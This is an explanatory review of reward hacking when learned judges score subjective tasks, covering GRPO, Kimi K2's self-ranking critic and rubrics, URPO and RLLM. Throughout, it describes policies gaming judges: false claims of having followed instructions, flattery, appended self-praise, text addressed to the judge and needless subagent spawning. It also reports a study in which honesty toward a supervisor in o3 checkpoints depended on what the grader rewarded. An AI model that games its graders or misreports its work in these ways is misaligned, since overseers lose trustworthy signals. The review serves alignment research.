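# Can an AI judge tested on checkable tasks be trusted to score subjective ones? The evidence on reward hacking

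## Learned judges, checkable tasks and reward hacking

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text. Its developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the score the *reward*. During reinforcement learning, the policy has no example answers to copy and learns only from the scores.

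A short program can score some tasks by comparing the last number in a solution with an answer key, or by running submitted code against a set of tests. These are *checkable tasks* ("verifiable" in most papers). Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, gives mathematics and competition coding as typical examples, and says that writing a research report usually isn't checkable. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to rewards based on such checks. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer, so developers can train against it for longer.

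No program can check whether a short story is good or a reply was helpful. Comparing the story with a reference story does not help, since two good stories may share hardly a sentence. People could read and score the answers, but reinforcement learning needs a great many scores. A run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) is small by industry standards, yet its 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, require 76,800 scores. For *subjective tasks* like these, developers therefore use a *judge*, a learned model whose scores or verdicts on the policy's answers serve as the reward. The judge makes mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them. One proposed remedy is *staged validation*, which means training or testing the judge on checkable tasks, where its mistakes can be detected, before using its scores on subjective tasks as reward.

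### Numbers and written verdicts

The older type of judge is the reward model, which outputs only a number. Developers take a language model and add a final layer that produces a single value. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked the one they prefer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r* is the model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of this design to compressing many people's varied and context-dependent preferences into one number.

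A language-model judge receives the prompt, one or more answers and instructions, then writes its verdict as text. In medicine and science, the instructions often include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The judge may grade a single answer, pick the better of two, or compare an answer with a reference solution. Some judges state the verdict immediately, while reasoning judges first write an analysis of the answer. Wolfe reports that asking for an explanation before the score improves accuracy. Wolfe also lists the judges' known biases: they tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves, and they struggle to grade problems they cannot solve.

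The training algorithm needs a number in either case. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have their judges grade answers from 0 to 9. The reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so a judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. When their judge compares pairs instead, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beats.

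### How GRPO turns scores into learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, now a standard method for this kind of training. One round goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; Lyu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use eight.
2. The judge scores every answer, which gives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G.
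3. The algorithm works out each answer's *advantage*, a measure of how far it did better or worse than its group.
4. It assigns that advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, then shifts the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. A clipping rule takes away the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update.

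The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

The older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict an answer's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the compute needed to train that network.

When a judge only accepts (1) or rejects (0) each answer in a group of eight, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer as √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)), where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts six answers, each of the six gets an advantage of 0.54. If it accepts only one, that answer gets 2.47 and the other seven get about −0.35 each. If it accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

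This arithmetic matters for exploitation because the formula does not depend on whether an accepted answer is correct. On a prompt that the policy can seldom solve, the only answer the judge accepts may well be wrong, and GRPO then reinforces it more than four times as strongly as it would a correct answer in the easier group. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would weaken the effect. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it would also give less weight to questions with a few correct answers among many failures, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

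The original form of GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. It measures drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Lyu and colleagues leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues also omit it from their main runs, because they found that it brought no improvement. Without the penalty, only the judge's scores limit how the policy changes.

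### What a judge's accuracy measures

Developers usually rate a judge by its *static accuracy*, meaning how often it is right on a fixed set of answers, outside any training. That figure doesn't distinguish between rejecting a right answer, which wastes a good example, and accepting a wrong one, which rewards a bad example. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measures it by setting a passing score at which the judge accepts 80% of the right answers before training, then counting how many wrong answers reach that score as training goes on.

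Random errors in the reward do surprisingly little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with errors deliberately added to the rewards from unit tests on code. With 5% of right answers rejected, raising the share of wrong answers accepted from 5% to 50% lowered the policy's best average test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, though each setting rests on essentially one random seed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, wrong answers die out and the noise mostly slows training as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, but wrong answers take over if it accepts a smaller share.

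A learned judge's mistakes, however, are rarely random. They cluster around features of the text, which the policy controls, so the policy can learn to produce those features. Random errors would give it no such pattern to learn. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and errs only on the ten wrong solutions that end with a confident claim to have double-checked the result. Its static accuracy is 99% and its false-positive rate is 2%. If the policy learns to end every solution that way, the false-positive rate on its new answers is 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

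### Reward hacking as two diverging curves

*Reward hacking* occurs when the policy's score from its judge rises while the quality that the score stands for stays flat or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term for things like length and flattery, and noise. Training raises this sum, and hacking begins when the gains come from the bias term and true quality no longer improves.

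An experimenter cannot detect reward hacking from the judge's scores alone, because they rise whether the model's answers are improving or the model is exploiting the judge. The experimenter also needs a *gold evaluator*, a trusted standard that plays no part in the reward. This can be an answer key, a stronger model or people. When both scores are plotted over the course of training, hacking appears where the judge's score keeps rising and the gold score does not.

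This design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against them. The score the large model gave those policies rose at first and later fell. Later studies have repeated the experiment with language-model judges. They include work by Liu and colleagues on general chat and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) on creative writing.

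For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), a little over a third of the way to the point where the policy has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, which moves the peak further out but does not remove it. The amount of preference data also matters, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons.

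The gold score does not rise and then fall in every hacked run. If the judge accepts many wrong answers from the start, the gold score may never rise. Wang reports mathematics runs in which the judge's acceptance rate rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The strength of the evidence also depends on the gold evaluator. Persuasive wording can't change an answer key, but a gold model is itself a learned judge and may share the training judge's weaknesses. A fall in its score is therefore good evidence of hacking, while a rise is weaker evidence of quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

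### Testing, initial training and continual updating

"Validating a judge on checkable tasks" can mean three different procedures, and evidence for one of them does not automatically count for another.

In a one-time test, developers measure the judge on checkable answers and use it only if it passes. The judge's weights do not change. Wang applied this kind of test to three of the judges, requiring an AUC of at least 0.60 on answers from the policy before its reinforcement learning began. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing earns 0.5 and 0.60 was a low threshold. A test can also check for specific weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues submit stock non-answers, such as a single opening brace, to each judge and count how often it accepts them.

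Initial training, unlike the one-time test, changes the judge. Developers use the answer key to label a collection of solutions right or wrong, train the judge on those labels, and then typically freeze it. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels of this kind before it scored the policy. Staged validation covers both initial training and the one-time test. Both are limited because the judge is trained or tested only on answers that exist before the policy starts adapting to it.

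Continual updating keeps training the judge while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* tried this too, because an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed. It retrained the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and results improved over two rounds, mostly in the first. That judge scored the same kind of mathematics it was retrained on. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which checkable prompts keep updating a judge that also scores subjective work.

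The theory gives some reason to expect a benefit from refreshing a judge. Gao and colleagues estimate that training a new reward model at each of *k* equal stages adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same throughout. But the estimate assumes fresh gold labels for the tasks in training, and an answer key cannot supply them for a subjective task, so what the judge learns from mathematics has to transfer. If the policy starts ending wrong solutions with false assurances, the answer key will expose the habit, and the judge may learn to distrust such assurances in essays too. But mathematics problems are unlikely to expose a habit of overloading short stories with ornate imagery.

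Whether any of these procedures works depends on three questions. The first is whether a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of answers stays reliable once a policy is optimised against it. Checkable tasks are the best place to test this, because the answer key can serve as the gold evaluator. The second is whether accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones. Experimenters can study this without training a policy, by comparing a judge's verdicts on writing before and after it trains on mathematics or code. The third is whether grounding the judge in checkable tasks reduces reward hacking on subjective ones. Testing this requires training runs that differ only in whether the judge had that grounding, with a gold evaluator scoring the subjective answers. Favourable answers to the first two questions would be encouraging but would not settle the third, because a judge can rank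 existing stories well and still reward a trick that none of them contains.

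## Kimi K2: a critic updated on checkable tasks and used on subjective ones

Kimi K2 is a language model with about a trillion parameters, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning on checkable and subjective tasks together. Answer keys and test programs scored mathematics and code, while the model ranked its own answers for creative writing and open-ended questions. The Kimi team calls the model the actor when it answers and the critic when it ranks. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a judge because its rankings set the reward.

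While the policy trained, Moonshot kept updating the critic on the policy's answers to checkable prompts. Moonshot hoped that what the critic learned from mathematics and code would improve its rankings of essays and stories.

### How the critic ranks answers

Moonshot began training K2 as a critic during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It included a mixture of public and in-house preference data at this stage so that K2 could already compare answers when reinforcement learning began. Moonshot does not report how much of this data it used or how often the resulting critic agreed with people.

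In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The team gives no formula for turning the ranking into a reward. One simple option, which Liu and colleagues use, is to set each answer's reward to the share of the other answers it beats.

Comparing answers only with others in the same group would make reward hacking harder to see. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the answers are. The usual warning sign, a rise in the critic's average score over training, therefore cannot appear. To see a rise, an experimenter would need the critic to compare new answers with a fixed set from earlier in training.

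K2's learning algorithm differs somewhat from GRPO. For each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it tries to make this quantity small:

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r̄*(*x*) − τ log[π(*y*|*x*) / π_old(*y*|*x*)])²

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward, π and π_old are the probabilities that the new and previous policies give the answer, and τ is a positive constant. The quantity is zero when the new probability equals the old one multiplied by e^((*r* − *r̄*)/τ). If τ were 0.4, the target for an answer that beat 90% of its rivals would be 2.7 times its old probability, and the target for one that beat 10% would be 0.37 times. A larger τ means smaller changes. The formula limits how far the new policy moves from the previous one, but not how far it moves from the original model, so small steps towards whatever the critic ranks highly can add up over many rounds.

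### The rubrics and a side effect

The critic applies three sets of rubrics. The core set describes how Moonshot wants its assistant to behave, and the prescriptive set is meant to stop reward hacking. The Kimi team lists both in an appendix. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction, and the company has not published it.

| Set | Criterion | What the critic looks for |
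|---|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance | A concise answer that meets the user's intent, avoids long lists unless the task needs them, and picks one option when the user wants a choice |
| Core | Conversational fluency and engagement | A natural, coherent dialogue with relevant observations, a suitable tone and well-judged follow-up questions |
| Core | Objective and grounded interaction | A focus on the request, with no flattery and no commentary on the query itself |
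| Prescriptive | Initial praise | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Prescriptive | Explicit justification | No sentence explaining why the answer is good or how it met the request |

Both prescriptive rules target sentences that can raise an answer's ranking without improving the answer. For example, the policy can easily add a closing line about how thoroughly it has covered the question, which could lead the critic to rank the answer first. Such rules work only against tricks the developers already know. The rule on praise is also narrow, since a compliment in the second sentence does not break it. Only the broader core criterion on flattery would count against that answer.

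Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory, but the critic keeps some freedom to weigh the criteria against its "internal priors" (the preferences it has already learned). The Kimi team presents this as an advantage because the critic's judgments can adapt as the policy changes. But the standard the critic applies can also drift, even though the rubric's wording stays fixed.

The appendix also acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The team attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the core rubric on clarity, which rewards a single decisive answer. (Neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions hedging, so the ban may come from a broad reading of the rule on justification or from a rule missing from the list.) K2 may therefore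 overstate its certainty. A person asking which of two job offers to accept may be better served by an answer that admits what it depends on. The rubrics favour ranking that answer lower, so a defence against reward hacking has itself made the score a less accurate measure of quality.

### The check for false claims of compliance

Moonshot uses a separate safeguard on tasks that test whether the model follows complicated instructions. A code interpreter checks requirements such as length, and a language-model judge checks those that need interpretation, such as tone. The model could try to satisfy that judge by claiming to have followed an instruction when it has not, so Moonshot added a "hack-check" layer to detect such claims.

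The rubric on explicit justification penalizes an answer for describing its own merits, even if the description is true. The hack-check targets only false claims, so it has to determine whether the answer followed the instructions. That is easy for a word limit, but for tone it presumably relies on another model, which the policy might also learn to mislead. The team does not describe how the hack-check works or report how many false claims it caught and missed.

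### How checkable answers update the critic

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot continuously updates the critic using the policy's latest answers to checkable prompts. The Kimi team writes that this step "distills objective performance signals" into the critic, but does not give the form of the training examples. A natural version would pair a right and a wrong answer to the same problem and train the critic to rank the right one higher. K2's problems would suit this well because Moonshot kept only those of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model could solve them. The policy should therefore produce both right and wrong answers to many of them.

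However, some of the tasks Moonshot calls verifiable have no answer key. Its "Verifiable Rewards Gym" includes mathematics, science questions, Sudoku and other logic puzzles, competition programming, and software repairs with unit tests. It also includes the instruction-following tasks that a language model partly grades, a learned judge that looks for factual claims that the context doesn't support, and another judge that decides whether an attempt to elicit unsafe output has succeeded. Moonshot does not specify which of these tasks it uses to update the critic. If it uses all of them, some of the "objective" signal comes from other learned judges, and the critic may learn their mistakes.

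K2's critic ranks subjective answers from the start of reinforcement learning, while it is still learning from checkable ones. Unlike Wang, the Kimi team describes no minimum score that the critic must reach first, and no rule for withdrawing it if its accuracy falls. K2 is therefore an example of continual training, and its results cannot show whether requiring the critic to pass a test would work.

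### Why mathematics might improve judgments of writing

The Kimi team argues that the updates "ground" the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data, so that progress on checkable tasks improves its rankings where no explicit reward exists. This is plausible for some qualities, because many subjective tasks have parts that are right or wrong. A travel plan can schedule a museum visit on a day when the museum is closed, and an essay can contradict its own opening. A critic that has learned to find the faulty step in a proof may get better at spotting these errors. The team wants its subjective rewards to cover factuality, depth of reasoning and creativity, and the case for transfer is stronger for the first two.

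The argument holds only if checking answers and judging writing rely on the same skill. A judge that does well on correctness can still be poor at judging writing. For example, being able to find a wrong step in a proof may not help it decide which of two coherent stories, both free of factual errors, has the better ending.

It also needs the policy's bad habits to show up on both kinds of task. Suppose the policy opens half of its mathematics answers with a compliment, and those answers are right as often as the others. The answer key then gives the critic no reason to reward or penalise compliments, though it may weaken an existing preference for them. If the policy flatters only in replies to personal questions, the mathematics data contain no flattery for the critic to learn from.

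If hesitant solutions to mathematics problems are wrong more often than confident ones, updating the critic on those problems could teach it to prefer confident answers. Applying that preference to subjective questions would add to the overconfidence that the rubrics already encourage. The Kimi team has published nothing that would confirm or rule out this effect.

Finally, the updates have to keep pace with the policy. The team writes that the critic recalibrates "in lockstep" with the policy but doesn't report how often the updates happen or how many examples each one uses. Even frequent updates help only with changes in the policy that show up in its answers to checkable prompts.

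### One model as author and judge

The policy and the critic also come from the same model, so they may share blind spots. If K2 has learned a wrong date for a battle, the policy may write that date in an essay and the critic may accept it. In mathematics, the answer key exposes a shared error. For the essay, the only outside corrections are the preference data from before reinforcement learning and the human-written rubrics, which may not mention the date.

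Two of the biases that Wolfe lists are relevant here. The first is that judges tend to favour their own answers. This does less harm here because K2 wrote every answer in the group, so favouring them all equally does not change the ranking. Favouring the answers most typical of K2 would still matter, because training on that preference would make the policy's writing more uniform. The second bias is that judges struggle to grade problems they cannot solve, and comparing K2's answers only with one another does not remove it.

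The arrangement also has advantages. Finding a flaw in a finished answer can be easier than avoiding it while writing, and a rubric can point the critic to something the policy missed. A critic built from a strong model also starts with much of the policy's knowledge, whereas a small frozen judge may not understand the policy's better answers.

The Kimi team does not make clear whether the policy and the critic share one set of weights during reinforcement learning. If they do, every update that trains the policy to write what the critic scores highly also changes the critic, so a quirk in its scoring could reinforce itself. Two separate copies would avoid that feedback but would still start with the same blind spots.

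### What K2's results can show

K2 writes well by the measures the Kimi team reports. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, where a language model compares the answers, its win rate was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. On LMSYS Arena, a public site where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on July 17, 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes.

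These figures show that a developer can train a strong writer with a self-critique reward. We can't tell from them whether updating the critic on checkable tasks helped, because the Kimi team reports no training run without the updates. The team did run controlled comparisons of other parts of K2. For example, it trained two small models with and without a technique for stabilising training, and compared three ways of reusing encyclopedia text.

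Other features of K2's training may have limited reward hacking. Moonshot capped the length of answers and penalised those that ran over, which would limit how much the policy could raise its score by padding. It also kept training the policy on a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples, which would tend to keep its writing from getting much worse. The published results cannot separate these effects from those of the rubrics, the critic updates or the quality of the original model.

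The human votes are better evidence of quality than the Arena-Hard score, which comes from another learned judge. But they compare K2 with other companies' models, not with its own earlier versions, so they cannot show whether its writing stopped improving at some point while training kept pushing it toward the critic's preferences.

A blog post, *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, goes further and credits K2's rubrics with limiting reward hacking. It argues that a few tightly defined rules are hard to exploit, and points to K2's first place on a creative-writing leaderboard. The argument fits the two prescriptive rules reasonably well, but the core rubrics are broad, and a policy could find many ways to seem engaging. A leaderboard position also can't isolate the effect of the rubrics, which would require comparison with a run without them. URPO and RLLM, two openly published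 experiments that train judges on checkable tasks, offer better evidence about the effect of that training.

### Reinforcement learning can make a model attend more to its grader

The argument for grounding has so far concerned the critic, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also changes the policy. A study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research suggests that this change may be unhelpful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards.

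They measure it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation) prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A general preference for comprehensions would raise both rates and largely cancel out.

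Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, without the grader.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether the grader described in the invented documents rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

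To test the measure, the researchers used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. The training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5, the successor to K2, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned reward hacking less strongly.

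In a system like K2, the same training could therefore improve the critic's accuracy and make the policy more responsive to whatever the critic rewards. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The finding also matters for K2's prescriptive rules. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its grader rewards. K2's policy could learn that the critic penalises opening compliments and look for other ways to score well.

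The evidence is indirect, however, because it comes from one training run of another company's model, and the researchers did not measure whether that model exploited a learned judge. They also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as by marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

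### Judges in later Kimi models

Moonshot used judges more widely in K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it scored tasks with checkable solutions by fixed rules and general tasks with language-model judges, which it called "generative reward models". It also applied these judges "on top of verified reward signals" to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts. The judges graded qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal.

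K2 used checkable signals to train the critic, which then ranked answers to other tasks, whereas in K2.5 these signals can contribute directly to the reward for the work the judge is grading. If an agent builds a web page, tests can check whether the buttons work while the judge rates the design. How much protection this gives depends on how the tests and the judge's score are weighted, which *Kimi K2.5* does not report. If the judge's score counts for enough, an attractive page with broken buttons could outscore a plain one that works. For a short story, there may be no tests to combine with the judge's score.

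To limit reward hacking, Moonshot uses several rubrics suited to different contexts. A trick that exploits the wording of one rubric may score lower under another, but a judge that applies all of them can make the same mistake each time. *Kimi K2.5* reports no comparison with a single rubric, and its description of the judges does not mention updating them on checkable answers, as K2 did with its critic. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), on a successor model, mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but no judge.

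*Kimi K2.5* also describes a form of reward hacking that needs no judge. Moonshot trained K2.5 to divide large tasks among several copies of a model working in parallel, and gave it a bonus for creating these subagents. A program can count subagents perfectly, but the count is a poor measure of teamwork, so a model can earn the bonus by launching many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot therefore added a reward for subtasks that the subagents completed, then gradually reduced both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the overall result. Moonshot could phase out the bonuses because it also rewarded that result. Developers can't do the same with a judge that provides the only reward for a subjective task.

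## URPO and RLLM: open experiments in training the judge on checkable tasks

Moonshot reported no run of Kimi K2 without the critic updates, but smaller teams have published similar comparisons. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that, like K2, answers prompts and scores its own answers. They then retrained it several times, leaving out a different kind of data each time.

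### One model with three sources of reward

URPO (Unified Reward and Policy Optimization) mixes three kinds of prompts in its training batches. GRPO updates the same weights on all three, and only the source of the reward differs.

On a checkable problem in mathematics or code, the model writes eight answers and a program marks each one right or wrong.

On a preference prompt, the model practises judging. It receives a question with two or more existing answers that people or other models have already ranked, and it writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree:

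τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (total number of pairs)

Four answers form six pairs. If the model's scores order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The reward ranges from −1 for an exact reversal to 1 for a perfect ranking.

On an open-ended prompt, the model writes eight answers, then scores all eight in a single judging prompt. Each score becomes that answer's reward. Training doesn't reward the judging itself on these prompts, so it doesn't directly push the model to score generously. Raising all eight scores equally would have no effect anyway, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

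For the first 100 steps, Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended prompts so that the model could learn to judge before its scores counted. This comes close to staged validation, but they added the prompts at a fixed step without requiring the judge to pass a test first. They report no run without the warm-up, so its effect is unknown.

### URPO against a separate judge

The main baseline used GRPO on the same checkable and open-ended prompts, but a separate frozen judge scored the open-ended answers. That judge wrote its scores as text, as URPO does, and had learned only from preference data. URPO and the baseline both started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

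URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. The starting model scored 41.61, and training with the separate judge raised the score to 42.24. Training with a reward model that outputs only a number lowered it to 36.40. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 24.73 before training to 32.66 with the separate judge and 35.66 with URPO.

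A program marked the mathematics answers in both runs, so better judging of mathematics cannot explain the three-point lead there. The runs differ in more than the choice of judge, because the URPO model also trained on preference data that the baseline's policy never saw. Practice at comparing answers may have helped it solve problems.

URPO also beat the baseline on AlpacaEval with other starting models, by 39.25 to 36.77 with Qwen3-8B and by 41.49 to 36.15 with a version of Llama 3.1 that had received extra training on reasoning. Training collapsed with the ordinary Llama 3.1. URPO's lead in mathematics shrank to one point with the reasoning-trained Llama and disappeared with Qwen3-8B, where URPO averaged 39.57 and the baseline 39.75.

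### What the checkable data added

The runs with different data mixtures are more useful for assessing the effect of checkable tasks. The table also includes RewardBench, which measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers.

| Preference : checkable : open-ended | AlpacaEval | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
| 1:2:1 | 42.61 | 35.09 | not reported |
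| 2:1:1 | 42.86 | 34.87 | not reported |
| 3:1:1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | not reported |
| 1:0:1 (no checkable data) | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1:1:0 (no open-ended prompts) | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 0:1:1 (no preference data) | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |
| Separate judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |

Removing the checkable data lowered the mathematics score by seven points, as one would expect. The effect on chat is less clear. AlpacaEval fell from 44.84 to 43.11, but three of the four mixtures that contained all three kinds of data scored even lower. Doubling the share of checkable data gave 42.61, lower than using none. The differences between mixtures are as large as the apparent benefit, so these runs do not show that checkable tasks made the model a better judge of its own chat answers.

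The model that scored 85.15 as a judge on RewardBench, against 83.55 for the separate judge, was trained without open-ended prompts. It never used its judgments as rewards and reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues highlight its RewardBench score and credit the reasoning data, but the model trained with open-ended prompts in place of checkable ones also beat the separate judge, with 84.70.

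The scores by category give the explanation little support. On reasoning comparisons, the model with checkable data scored 84.88, the model without it 85.30 and the separate judge 86.84. The unified models led mainly on difficult chat comparisons, where they scored 73.68 and 71.71, compared with 63.82 for the separate judge. That lead appeared with and without checkable data, so something else probably caused most of it.

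Preference data mattered far more. Without it, the RewardBench score was 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Evidently, a model can train extensively on mathematics and code and still be a poor judge. In their survey, Wang and colleagues take this as proof that a model that rewards itself strictly requires human preference data. Lu and colleagues limit the claim to training that starts from a base model, one with no earlier post-training.

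Lu and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. They report benchmark scores for the finished models, but no outside measure of the self-scored answers during training. AlpacaEval's grader is also a language model, so it may share the policy's weaknesses. Under URPO, an obvious exploit would be for an answer to include a sentence addressed to the judge, which reads all eight answers together. The final AlpacaEval score is evidence against a complete collapse of that kind, but it doesn't show whether quality peaked earlier in the run or whether the checkable data limited hacking.

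### RLLM: a larger judge for a smaller policy

A model that judges its own work may overlook the same mistakes it missed while producing it. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, used separate models for the two roles in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. Their method, RLLM, uses reinforcement learning first to train a judge with 32 billion parameters, then to train a much smaller policy, with 1.7 billion, against that judge.

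The judge was trained on mathematics and physics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The answers are objects such as equations, matrices and sets, which a solver can write in many equivalent forms.

1. Qwen3-1.7B, the future policy, wrote 16 solutions to each problem.
2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared each solution with the reference answer and labelled it right or wrong.
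3. The team balanced the two labels, which left 18,774 examples.

The judge read a solution without the reference answer, wrote an analysis and gave a verdict of 1 or 0. It earned a reward when the verdict matched the label. The team also trained a second version that could see the reference.

The answer key here was therefore partly another language model. To test such models, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify, a standard checking program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3. GPT-OSS-120B matched the human labels on 95% of them, and Math-Verify did so on 6%. Because the sample included only these disagreements, it understates Math-Verify's usual accuracy.

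Training on problems like these with a weaker checker can make the policy worse. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy, rewards from GPT-OSS-120B raised the average benchmark score from 13.31 to 31.80. With general-verifier, a small model that matched the human labels 83% of the time, the score fell to 9.54. Reward hacking would explain a fall below the starting point, but the team does not compare that checker's rewards with true accuracy during the run, so the cause is uncertain.

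### Results on easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems

In the main experiment, the policy trained on 3,000 hard-to-check mathematics problems. The team then tested it on five mathematics competitions with easily checked answers and on physics problems with hard-to-check answers, which o3 graded.

| Source of reward | Sees the reference answer? | Competition average | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
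| None (starting policy) | – | 35.20 | 15.57 |
| AceMath-7B, a numerical reward model | No | 36.12 | 16.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | No | 38.84 | 17.84 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | No | 41.88 | 16.48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | No | 41.29 | 16.36 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.41 | 18.75 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.67 | 15.95 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | Yes | 41.16 | 18.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.24 | 19.36 |

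The judges that write out their reasoning did much better than the three numerical reward models, of which AceMath was the best. Skywork-Reward-V2 led the public models on a newer version of RewardBench but raised the competition average by less than a point. The third model lowered the average to 29.75.

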